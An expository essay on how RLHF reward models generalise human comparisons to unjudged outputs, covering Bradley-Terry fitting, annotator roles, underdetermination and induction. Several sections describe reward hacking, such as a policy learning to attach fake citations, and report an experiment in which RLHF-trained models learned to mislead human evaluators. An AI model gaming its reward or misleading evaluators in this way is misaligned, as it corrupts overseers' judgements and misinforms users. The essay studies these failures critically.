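# Do reward models justify extending human judgements to new AI outputs?

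## From human comparisons to scores for new outputs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output written in response, and returns a number. A higher number stands for an output that people would judge better. Developers of large language models train reward models on human judgements, then use the numbers to train a second model or to pick the best of several outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), it first became popular with simulated robots and Atari games because it let researchers train a system without writing a formula for the behaviour they wanted. Good answers to open questions are also hard to define with a formula, because people can often tell which of two answers is better but cannot state the rule.

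People judge only a tiny fraction of the outputs a language model can produce. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a 2022 system whose recipe later developers built on, with about 33,000 prompts, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each prompt, people ranked between four and nine outputs, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces, the size that Chaudhari and colleagues give for Meta's LLaMA, there are about 10^450 different strings of 100 pieces. Most of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could read. Almost every score that a developer uses is therefore for a new output, one that no person has judged, which raises the question of what justifies relying on such scores.

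### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Suppose a developer wants a language model that answers health questions. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and hires annotators, whose judgements will train the reward model. Each annotator sees a question and two short answers and says which is better, a judgement called a comparison. One question is how long to wait before seeing a doctor about a cough. Answer A is to wait three weeks, but to go straight away if there is blood. Answer B is that most coughs clear up by themselves. The annotator picks A. None of the answers in the collection cites a source.

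The reward model is usually a copy of the language model itself. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last word-piece into one number, so the reward model begins with whatever the language model has already learned about text. Write r(A) for the number it assigns to answer A. To connect such numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths with some noise:

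P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of 73% that an annotator prefers A. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.269, or 1.313, if the annotator chose B. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

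Each comparison pushes the two scores in the direction of the annotator's choice, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the other choice. When A scores 1.0 higher than B, a vote for A widens the difference with force 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with force 0.73. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the difference stays at 1.0. The difference therefore reflects how often annotators choose A, not how much better A is. Annotators can often say how strong their preference is, but Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce this to which answer won. Meta included the strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

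The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to both scores for the cough question would not change any probability. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether an answer about coughs with a score of 1.2 is better or worse than an answer about vaccines with a score of 0.9. If A leads B by 1.0 and B leads a third answer C by 1.0, the formula puts A ahead of C by 2.0 and predicts that 88% of annotators would prefer A to C, even if no one ever compared the two. This prediction already extends human judgement to a new case, and it rests only on the assumption that one number per answer is enough to represent annotators' preferences.

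The extension is larger when the answers themselves are new. Later, the developer's language model starts writing long answers with citations. Its new answer to the cough question has 400 words and five references to medical journals, and the reward model gives it a score of 2.6. Answer A scored 1.2, so the formula gives an 80% probability that an annotator would prefer the long answer. Nobody has compared these two answers, or any pair that included an answer with citations. The 80% is calculated in the same way as the 73%, but only the 73% can rest on votes about the answers being compared.

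Chaudhari and colleagues give a Bayesian account of the fitting procedure that helps explain what the 80% rests on. They treat the reward model's parameters as a hypothesis and the comparisons as evidence for it. Fitting looks for the parameters that maximise the product of two terms. The first is how probable the parameters make the observed comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula supplies. The second is how plausible the parameters were beforehand, which represents everything in the network's design and training that favours some parameters over others. When there are many comparisons, the evidence can outweigh this prior plausibility. There are no direct comparisons for a long answer with citations, so its score depends on how the fitted parameters happen to generalise. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that fitting a flexible function to very limited feedback leads to inaccurate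 scores on inputs not seen in training. They give no error rate for any particular reward model, but their argument about the method shows why a good fit to past comparisons does not establish that scores for new outputs are accurate.

### Training a policy on the scores

The language model that produces the outputs is the policy. In the last step of RLHF the developer gives it prompts, lets it write answers, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective contains a brake:

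maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the model it started as. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. A constant added to all scores for a prompt drops out in the rescaling, so the arbitrary zero point does not affect the result. Differences between scores for the same prompt do have a large effect. With β at 1, an extra point makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real training only approaches this optimum, but it tends to shift probabilities in the same direction.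 An extra point is amplified equally whether it is deserved or a mistake by the reward model. Overoptimisation occurs when this goes so far that quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert points out that it still fits a reward model implicitly, because the change in an answer's probability relative to the starting model serves as the score. The method therefore still extends human judgements to unjudged outputs, but in a way that is harder to inspect.

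Learned preference scores are now used alongside other reward signals. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides the sources of reward into human feedback and automated feedback, which includes language models acting as judges, fixed rules, and tools such as compilers. According to Lambert (2026), the choice of signal depends mostly on the subject. In mathematics and programming, a short piece of code can compare the final answer with the known one or run a set of tests, and most such set-ups use no learned reward model. Preference scores are still used for style, helpfulness and other qualities without a definitive answer. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, ends with a stage that trains on both kinds of reward. A third option is to have a language model compare answers or grade them against a written rubric for each prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison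 costs a dollar or more and a machine one less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while machine data are less noisy but more biased, and he finds that machine data have not completely replaced human data. Companies do not publish the full recipes of their leading models, so this picture comes largely from open ones. For health advice, a program can check that a cited article exists, but a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge whether the answer as a whole serves the person who asked.

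### Predicting a judgement and deferring to it

The reward model gives the long answer 2.6. A developer who wants to rely on that score in training needs two kinds of warrant. Predictive warrant is reason to think that a score matches what specified people would judge under specified conditions, in this case that the annotators would prefer the long answer. Normative warrant is reason to let that judgement decide how the policy is trained. A developer can have either kind without the other.

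A score can have predictive warrant without normative warrant. Suppose the developer shows the long answer and answer A to the original annotators, and four in five choose the long one, as the formula predicted. The annotators have two minutes for each pair and no access to the journals, and they say the long answer looks well researched. But two of its five references do not support the sentences they follow, and one cited article does not exist. A policy trained on this score will learn to attach impressive references to whatever it writes.

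Suppose the developer replaces the original annotators with pharmacists and doctors who have an hour for each answer and open every reference. There is now a good case for training the policy towards their judgements. But the reward model was trained on short answers, among which the longer ones tended to be more complete, and it also rewards length in 400-word texts. It gives 2.6 to an answer that the clinicians would rank below A, so the score does not reflect their judgement.

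The specified people and specified conditions matter because a score that accurately predicts the judgements of hurried annotators may poorly predict those of clinicians with an hour to spend. A claim that a reward model is accurate is therefore incomplete without a description of whose judgement the score predicts and how those people work. In practice, the people often change between training and evaluation. Chaudhari and colleagues list this among the peculiarities of training language models: the people who evaluate the finished policy may differ from those whose feedback trained the reward model, in which case training and evaluation use different reward functions.

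A better fit to human comparisons cannot show that a reward model rewards the right things, because the loss measures only agreement with the annotators, whatever they prefer. The same formula would fit the comparisons just as readily if the annotators liked flattery, or confident answers to unanswerable questions. Early advocates of reward modelling saw this as a strength. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues described their approach as agnostic about the ethical paradigm and the user's preferences, provided that there is enough feedback. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) conclude that whoever builds an application with the method has to say whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. They also prefer to regard a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values, partly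 for historical reasons. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where the goal is something like keeping a machine stable with as little energy as possible, and success has a clear meaning. The mathematics stayed nearly the same when the goal became a good conversation, for which success has no such clear meaning.

The normative question seems easy when the annotators are the people who will use the product and the task is to choose a tone they like. Getting the tone right is then little more than matching what they would say. This is much less plausible for the cough question, where an answer that everybody likes can still lead someone to see a doctor too late.

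### Three ways an output can be new

The old comparisons are much more relevant to some new outputs than to others. They are most relevant to outputs of the same kind, such as another short answer without citations to a health question from the same pool. Nobody has judged this answer, but people have judged many like it. The developer can estimate how often the reward model is wrong by setting aside some comparisons before training and checking the scores against them.

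Outputs from a new domain or in a new style, such as the long answer with citations or a short answer to a legal question, are harder cases. For the answer with citations, the comparisons give no evidence on whether a reference makes an answer better, whether five are better than two, or how much a wrong one should lower the score. The reward model still returns a score, which may be a good one because the underlying language model was trained on many texts with references and may have learned what they are for. But comparisons held out from the original collection cannot confirm that the score is good, because they have no citations either.

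Other new outputs come from optimising the score, either by training a policy to produce answers that the reward model rates highly or by best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that the reward model grossly overrates. A check of 200 randomly drawn answers has an 82% chance of missing it. If we instead draw a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, and such an answer will then probably win. The reward model and the pool of answers are the same in both cases, but selecting by score favours the reward model's mistakes.

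Whether an output was found in this way depends on its history, which the text alone may not reveal. If the developer swaps in a different language model that happens to cite its sources, the long answers are new in style, but nobody selected them for their scores. If the policy learned to cite because citations raised its score, we should be more suspicious of the same text. Training would have produced something with a high score whether or not it was good, so the 2.6 is weaker evidence that the answer is good. The policy in the health example learned to cite through training, so its answers are both new in style and a product of optimisation.

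## What human judgements are evidence of

When an annotator prefers answer A to answer B on the cough question, the data record her choice but not her reason. She may have thought the company wants its system to mention blood, or she may have believed that three weeks is medically the right time to wait. Or the developer may have recruited her as a member of the public to help decide how such a system should talk about health. The Bradley-Terry formula treats her vote the same way in each case, but what would count as a correct score for the new 400-word answer differs between them.

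### Stand-ins, witnesses and representatives

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Annotators should choose what the designers would choose, and the designers have no reason to keep a vote they disagree with. So the high score for the long answer is correct if the designers would prefer that answer to A, which they can find out by reading it. A pharmacist's objection would show the score is wrong only if the designers care what pharmacists think.

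In the evidence role, annotators are more like witnesses. Their votes give the designers reason to believe something they might otherwise have got wrong. The votes may be evidence of a fact, such as whether it is safe to wait three weeks. In that case, a high score for the long answer is a mistake if its advice is dangerous, even if every annotator and designer would have preferred that answer. The votes may instead be evidence of what a community believes or values, such as whether it finds a blunt sentence about lung cancer offensive. A good survey of the community, but not a medical journal, could then show the score to be wrong.

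In the authority role, votes count because of who casts them. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything about the output. He doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developers consent to its decisions. A score is then correct if it matches what the group would decide. Critics could object that the developers chose or instructed the group badly, or that its view is too unreasonable to count as a view of harm, but they could not appeal to an independent right answer.

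Coyne applies the scheme to published systems. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft threshold for accepting annotators. Coyne classes this as extension. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret those two words as they saw fit. They did not filter for agreement, apart from banning a few people whose work was very poor, and hoped for something like the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as evidence, but that classification seems less certain. People who interpret "harmless" as they see fit may be reporting what they take to be a fact, or they may be saying what they like, and the wisdom of the crowd applies only if there is a fact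 for the crowd to be right about.

Both companies used annotators in more than one role. OpenAI also tested whether applicants could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, which is a test for witnesses, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers in a chat channel. Coyne argues that combining authority with extension is incoherent, because a developer who selects people for agreement and overrules them when they deviate removes the independence that gave their votes authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth, unless the designers simply want the annotators to get the facts right. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the court selects them.

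Mixing judgements made by different standards directly weakens a reward model's predictive warrant. OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own sense of the words or the community's. If annotators resolve this differently, the reward model fits a blend of answers to different questions, and its score for a new output doesn't predict anyone's answer to any of them. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) also note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that OpenAI first told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, then reversed the priority for the final evaluations. Even a reward model that had learned the first instruction perfectly would have failed when judged by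 the second.

Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and matching each with a role. For the cough question, clinicians would judge whether the advice is accurate, as witnesses to a fact. The designers would set the tone, over which Coyne thinks they have something like a property right. He reserves authority for matters on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a system should take a position on a political controversy. Each score then has its own test, so a failed reference counts against the accuracy score but not the tone score. The developer still has to decide how to weigh the scores when, for example, the long answer gains a point for tone and loses two for accuracy. Coyne concedes that his scheme leaves this open, but replies that a single pooled reward also contains such weights, which depend on whatever the annotators happened to notice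 in two minutes.

### Authority over outputs that nobody judged

Coyne's account of authority concerns the verdicts that representatives give, but most reward model scores are only forecasts of verdicts. Suppose the developer selects 500 adults at random, has them compare 10,000 pairs of health answers, and promises to abide by the result. The reward model then scores the long answer with citations, which the 500 never voted on, so its score is a forecast of their vote. Someone who can perfectly forecast a jury's verdict has no power to convict, and in the same way the score doesn't have the authority of a vote, even if it is accurate.

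Legislatures govern cases they never considered by passing general rules, which officials then apply. The 500 instead chose between pairs of answers, and the training procedure turned their choices into a function that scores everything else. Other functions would have fitted the same votes, and the 500 did not choose among them. Designers who use annotators as stand-ins don't have this problem, because they can examine the reward model, accept its errors and take responsibility for them. The problem doesn't arise for facts either, because whether three weeks is safe doesn't depend on who has voted on it.

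The developer could supply the missing step by asking the 500 to authorise the reward model itself. They could approve it for a stated range of prompts, inspect samples of its scores and keep the power to overrule them. They could also choose principles instead of judging pairs of outputs. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative body chooses written principles and a language model applies them to outputs. He regards this application as extending the body's judgements. The body has then at least endorsed something general, although a principle as vague as "avoid harm" would leave most hard cases to the model.

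Even without such a step, a forecast of the group's vote has some value. The developer has to train the policy on something, and an accurate forecast of what representative people would decide seems a better basis than the developer's own taste. But this argument depends entirely on the forecast's accuracy. The original votes count here only as evidence of what the group would say, and their authority plays no part.

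That evidence can fail without any sign of it in the old votes. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised the point after a talk about an early RLHF experiment in which people watched two clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to a backflip. She noted, in a question transcribed in *A Philosopher's Critique of RLHF* (2022), that these people knew what a backflip was. She said that an entirely new kind of event, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, could invalidate earlier judgements about what is better. She distinguished this from ordinary uncertainty, which is not knowing which of several familiar possibilities is true. For example, Answer A tells people to wait three weeks with a cough. The same 500 adults might reject it a month into a pandemic, but based on comparisons from the year before, we would still predict that they prefer it.

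### Errors that voting removes, and errors that it keeps

When annotators' judgements are evidence of a fact, the majority view of several annotators is usually more reliable than the judgement of one. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. Suppose three annotators judge which of two answers gives safer advice. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five annotators and 92.2% with eleven.

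A reward model fits one function to thousands of votes on similar answers, so annotators' random errors tend to cancel even if no two people judge the same pair. On outputs like those in its training data, it may therefore be more accurate than any single annotator.

The gain from extra annotators depends on how independent their mistakes are. If the three annotators always make mistakes on the same pairs, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one annotator. Real cases will often lie in between. Suppose that in one pair out of five the worse answer looks better researched, and each annotator picks the better answer only 10% of the time. On all other pairs, each is right 85% of the time. Each annotator's average is still 70% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 85%). A majority of three is now right on 93.9% of the ordinary pairs but only 2.8% of the misleading ones, or 75.7% overall. With hundreds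 of annotators, the majority would be right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy could never rise above 80%.

A reward model will learn the annotators' shared mistake too. Unlike random slips, a weakness for impressive references is related to the text of the answers, so training fits it like any other preference. The policy then learns to write what the reward model overrates. Suppose this raises the share of misleading pairs from one in five to four in five. The same annotators, working as carefully as before, are now right 25% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 85%). Their earlier accuracy of 70% was for a mixture of outputs that the policy no longer produces.

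The theorem also applies only when there is a right answer. Coyne accepts this kind of reasoning for objective facts, where a majority vote can be a good estimate. If the question is what a divided community thinks, the minority's judgements are not errors for a majority vote to correct.

### Judging what one cannot fully see

Annotators who prefer the long answer without opening its references are judging it as if the references check out. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a real example of this problem. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Their approval was good evidence that they valued grasping, but misleading evidence about how the hand had moved. Lang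 and Forré propose modelling what the person believed and treating the feedback as a judgement of the believed behaviour instead of the actual behaviour.

They describe behaviour by its features, meaning the properties that the person cares about:

value = sum over features of (actual strength of the feature × how much the person cares about it)

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × how much the person cares about it)

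Suppose a health answer can have two features: it looks thorough, and its sources support the text. An annotator who never opens the references assumes that every thorough-looking answer with references has both features in full, and rates it 4. Looking thorough might contribute 1 point and support 3, or looking thorough 3 and support 1, or looking thorough all 4. We can't tell which from any number of these ratings, because the annotator always assumes the two features occur together. A thorough-looking answer whose sources don't support it could therefore be worth 1, 3 or 4 by the annotator's own standards.

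Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the annotator's beliefs vary enough across cases to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. In the example, showing the annotator some answers along with a report that their references had failed a check would help. The result assumes that the developer knows what annotators believe about each output, which is hard to find out in practice. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might supply a workable substitute, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

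Annotators may also have mistaken beliefs about what a system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a long detour. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the clip of the cliff road. If a car trained on that preference imitates the clip imperfectly, it may go over the edge, and a preference for the detour would have been better. The paper's model of annotators' choices keeps the usual logistic formula but replaces the score with the value of the action given how the annotator believes the system will behave afterwards.

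In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulated experiments, they found that it was often a mistake for annotators to assume that the system acts optimally. These beliefs matter most when annotators see only part of a task, such as the opening steps of a program that an AI agent is writing. Annotators judging a finished answer to a health question have less to guess about what comes next, but they may still have to guess about its references.

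### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how training a model affects people's ability to judge its answers. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. One read questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established which answer was correct. The other wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

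The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from human judgements of arguments on this same task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares the outputs of two models. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on a few simple tests of their own, and passing the two easiest tests correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

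Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
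|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs themselves became barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. Carelessness does not seem to explain their errors, since they used their full three minutes both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Their comments suggest that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. A reward model that predicted these evaluators perfectly would have approved about two thirds of that model's wrong answers.

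The experiment is now much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage, so they could score how right an argument sounded but couldn't check whether it was correct. The policy was given only the first few hundred word-pieces of each passage. Using GPT-4o to check, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Training could therefore teach the policy little except persuasion, because the policy usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it.

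Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the programming task. The code had also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

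Wen's group replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that common training software cuts off long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. The second argument is weaker because their own evaluators had the passage, so the reward models were given less information than the people whose judgement they stood in for.

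The measurements on people still hold after the critique. The evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers that the trained model argued for, so three-minute judgements can be poor evidence about facts when the writer argues well. But the experiment no longer shows that a standard training set-up produces such a writer. The rerun does not show the opposite either, because Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy and did not repeat the human study. The repaired policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers may be more or less convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

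### What one score means when people disagree

Suppose again that 73% of votes favour answer A over B, so the fitted scores differ by 1.0. Every annotator might be unsure and choose A about 73% of the time, or 73 annotators in 100 might always prefer A while the other 27 always prefer B. The formula gives the same score difference in both cases, and no reward model can match more than 73% of the individual votes on such a pair.

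How the developer should interpret the split depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the designers or report a medical fact, the 27% are probably wrong, and it is reasonable to train towards A. If they report what a community thinks, the developer should report the split itself. If they have the authority to decide, someone has to justify a rule for settling the disagreement. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual default, and that it is easiest to defend when the people who lose one vote can expect to win others. Standard RLHF settles the disagreement without any such justification. When β is small, training amplifies A's one-point lead so strongly that the wishes of the 27% barely affect what the policy writes.

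A single score also depends on the make-up of the pool. If the people who always want A are 73% of the annotators but only 40% of the users, most users would prefer B, although nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind. González Barman and colleagues report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In a voluntary survey, 22% of respondents gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. This matters little if the contractors were there to reproduce the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, but a great deal if someone treats the resulting scores as the public's view.

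González Barman and colleagues object to averaging annotators' judgements. They argue that disagreement often reflects real complexity or ambiguity, and that current methods turn it into a "pseudo consensus". They want developers to recruit more varied annotators and let pluralistic panels write the instructions. They would also have annotators discuss and revise their judgements, and would consider keeping several reward functions for different groups. They argue for these changes on grounds of accuracy as well as fairness. In Condorcet's terms, people from different backgrounds are less likely to share the same mistakes. Primatologists, for example, long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

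This is a good reason to vary the pool even for factual questions, but it doesn't support preserving every disagreement about them. If a pharmacist and a layperson disagree about a dose, the developer should find out who is right. González Barman and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest giving more weight to people with relevant expertise, and they acknowledge a tension between expertise and breadth. They must also decide where pluralism ends. They would keep racist and sexist values out of the instructions and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary, but they admit that applying it is far from trivial.

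Several reward models, one for each group, seem more faithful to human judgements than a single model on tone and on questions that divide a society. They would let the developer see when an answer pleases one group and annoys another, which a single score would hide. But each model would learn from fewer comparisons, so it would have to extend them further to score a new output. Someone would also have to decide which group's model should count for each new prompt.

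## Why past judgements fit more than one rule

Suppose the developer fixes every problem with the judgements themselves. Clinicians replace the original annotators, spend an hour on each pair, and are told to judge only whether the advice is accurate. They compare 10,000 pairs of short health answers from the old collection, in which no answer cites a source. The developer then has excellent evidence about short answers, but still needs to score a 400-word answer with five references. Any finite set of judgements is consistent with several rules that disagree on new cases. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and judging the same answers more carefully does not reduce it.

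### Two rules that tie on every comparison

One rule for scoring health answers, the accuracy rule, gives each answer between 0 and 2.6 points, depending only on how accurate its advice is. Another, the citation rule, scores answers without citations as the accuracy rule does, but gives the full 2.6 points to any answer with citations, even if the cited articles do not exist.

Under both rules, answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, so both rules give a 73% probability that a clinician prefers A, and the same loss for each vote. The rules also give identical scores in the other 9,999 comparisons, because the part of the citation rule that mentions citations never applies to them. The likelihood of the whole collection is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes, so it is also the same under both rules.

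In the Bayesian account that Chaudhari and colleagues give, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses like this:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood under accuracy rule / likelihood under citation rule)

The ratio here is exactly 1, so if the accuracy rule was ten times as plausible as the citation rule before anyone voted, it is still ten times as plausible after 10,000 votes. A million more votes on short answers wouldn't change the odds.

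The rules score the long answer differently. Suppose the accuracy rule gives it 0.4 because its references are faulty, while the citation rule gives it 2.6. The probability that a clinician prefers it to A is then 31% under the accuracy rule and 80% under the citation rule. Training amplifies this difference. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the accuracy rule makes the long answer about 3,000 times less likely relative to A than before training, while the best policy under the citation rule makes it 1.2 million times more likely.

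A few comparisons between A and the long answer would distinguish the accuracy rule from the citation rule. A vote for A is 69% likely under the accuracy rule and 20% likely under the citation rule, so each such vote multiplies the odds in favour of the accuracy rule by about 3.5, and five independent votes multiply them by about 500. But other rules would still fit the enlarged collection as well as the accuracy rule does, such as one that gives top marks to answers with more than five references, or one that gives them to answers that cite court rulings.

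The citation rule may even be the right one for some people. If the hurried annotators who liked the long answer had judged the short answers as well as the clinicians did, they would have produced much the same 10,000 votes. The citation rule would then have predicted their next vote better than the accuracy rule.

### What unlimited comparisons would fix

Theorists study the related question of identifiability, which is whether we could recover the reward function from unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a reward function partially identifiable if another one leads to exactly the same human feedback. No amount of that feedback can distinguish the two functions.

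Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a reassuring result, which *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates. The result applies when a system acts in several steps and people compare whole sequences of steps, choosing between them according to the logistic formula. Anyone who knew the choice probabilities for all pairs of sequences could work out the total reward of every sequence, up to one constant. The rewards of individual steps may remain ambiguous, but the probabilities still determine the best policy, because it depends only on the totals and the constant doesn't affect it.

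For language models there is one such constant for each prompt, and it is also harmless. So comparisons can in principle provide everything needed to determine the policy, if they cover every pair of answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) includes this condition in its definition, which refers to an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences.

A real collection leaves out most possible comparisons. We can draw a dot for every possible answer to the cough question and a line between any two answers that somebody has compared. InstructGPT's annotators ranked at most nine outputs per prompt, so at most nine dots would have lines. With enough votes, the comparisons determine the score differences within a connected group but not between groups, because we can add any constant to all the scores in one group without changing the probability of any vote. An answer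 that nobody has compared with another forms a group of its own, so its score could be anything.

Strictly speaking, this also holds for a short answer that differs from A by one word. Only the assumption that similar texts deserve similar scores connects that answer to A, and this assumption comes from the network and its training, not from the votes. It is usually safe for a one-word change, but to apply it to the long answer we would first have to know which similarities matter.

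Past judgements can fit more than one rule even when people are asked a different kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate an average score and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, so the method adds information about how likely each response is to pass two fixed thresholds. The paper proves that the average and the spread then have unique values, but only for prompts and responses that can occur in the data distribution. If no response in the collection has citations, the accuracy rule and the citation rule still fit the judgements equally well.

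### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

Three well-known philosophical arguments start from this gap between past cases and new ones. People often treat them as one argument, but they raise different doubts about a reward model.

The oldest argument comes from David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of a 1748 book. Bread has nourished him before, and he asks why he should extend this experience to other objects, "which for aught we know, may be only in appearance similar". Logic doesn't provide a reason, since something could look like snow but taste of salt or burn like fire without contradiction. Past success doesn't provide one either, because any argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using such an argument to support that assumption is circular. Hume concludes that we do not make this step by reasoning.

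Hume's doubt applies to the clinicians even if we know exactly which rule they have followed. If they have followed the accuracy rule so far, why should they judge next month's answers by it? They might change how they judge, as in L. A. Paul's example of a pandemic that overturns earlier judgements.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published his "new riddle of induction" in 1955. Call something grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they predict different colours for emeralds not examined by that date. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains how this differs from Hume's problem of justifying the belief that a regularity will continue.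 Goodman accepts that we cannot justify that belief, and asks why we regard "green" as projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases, but not "grue".

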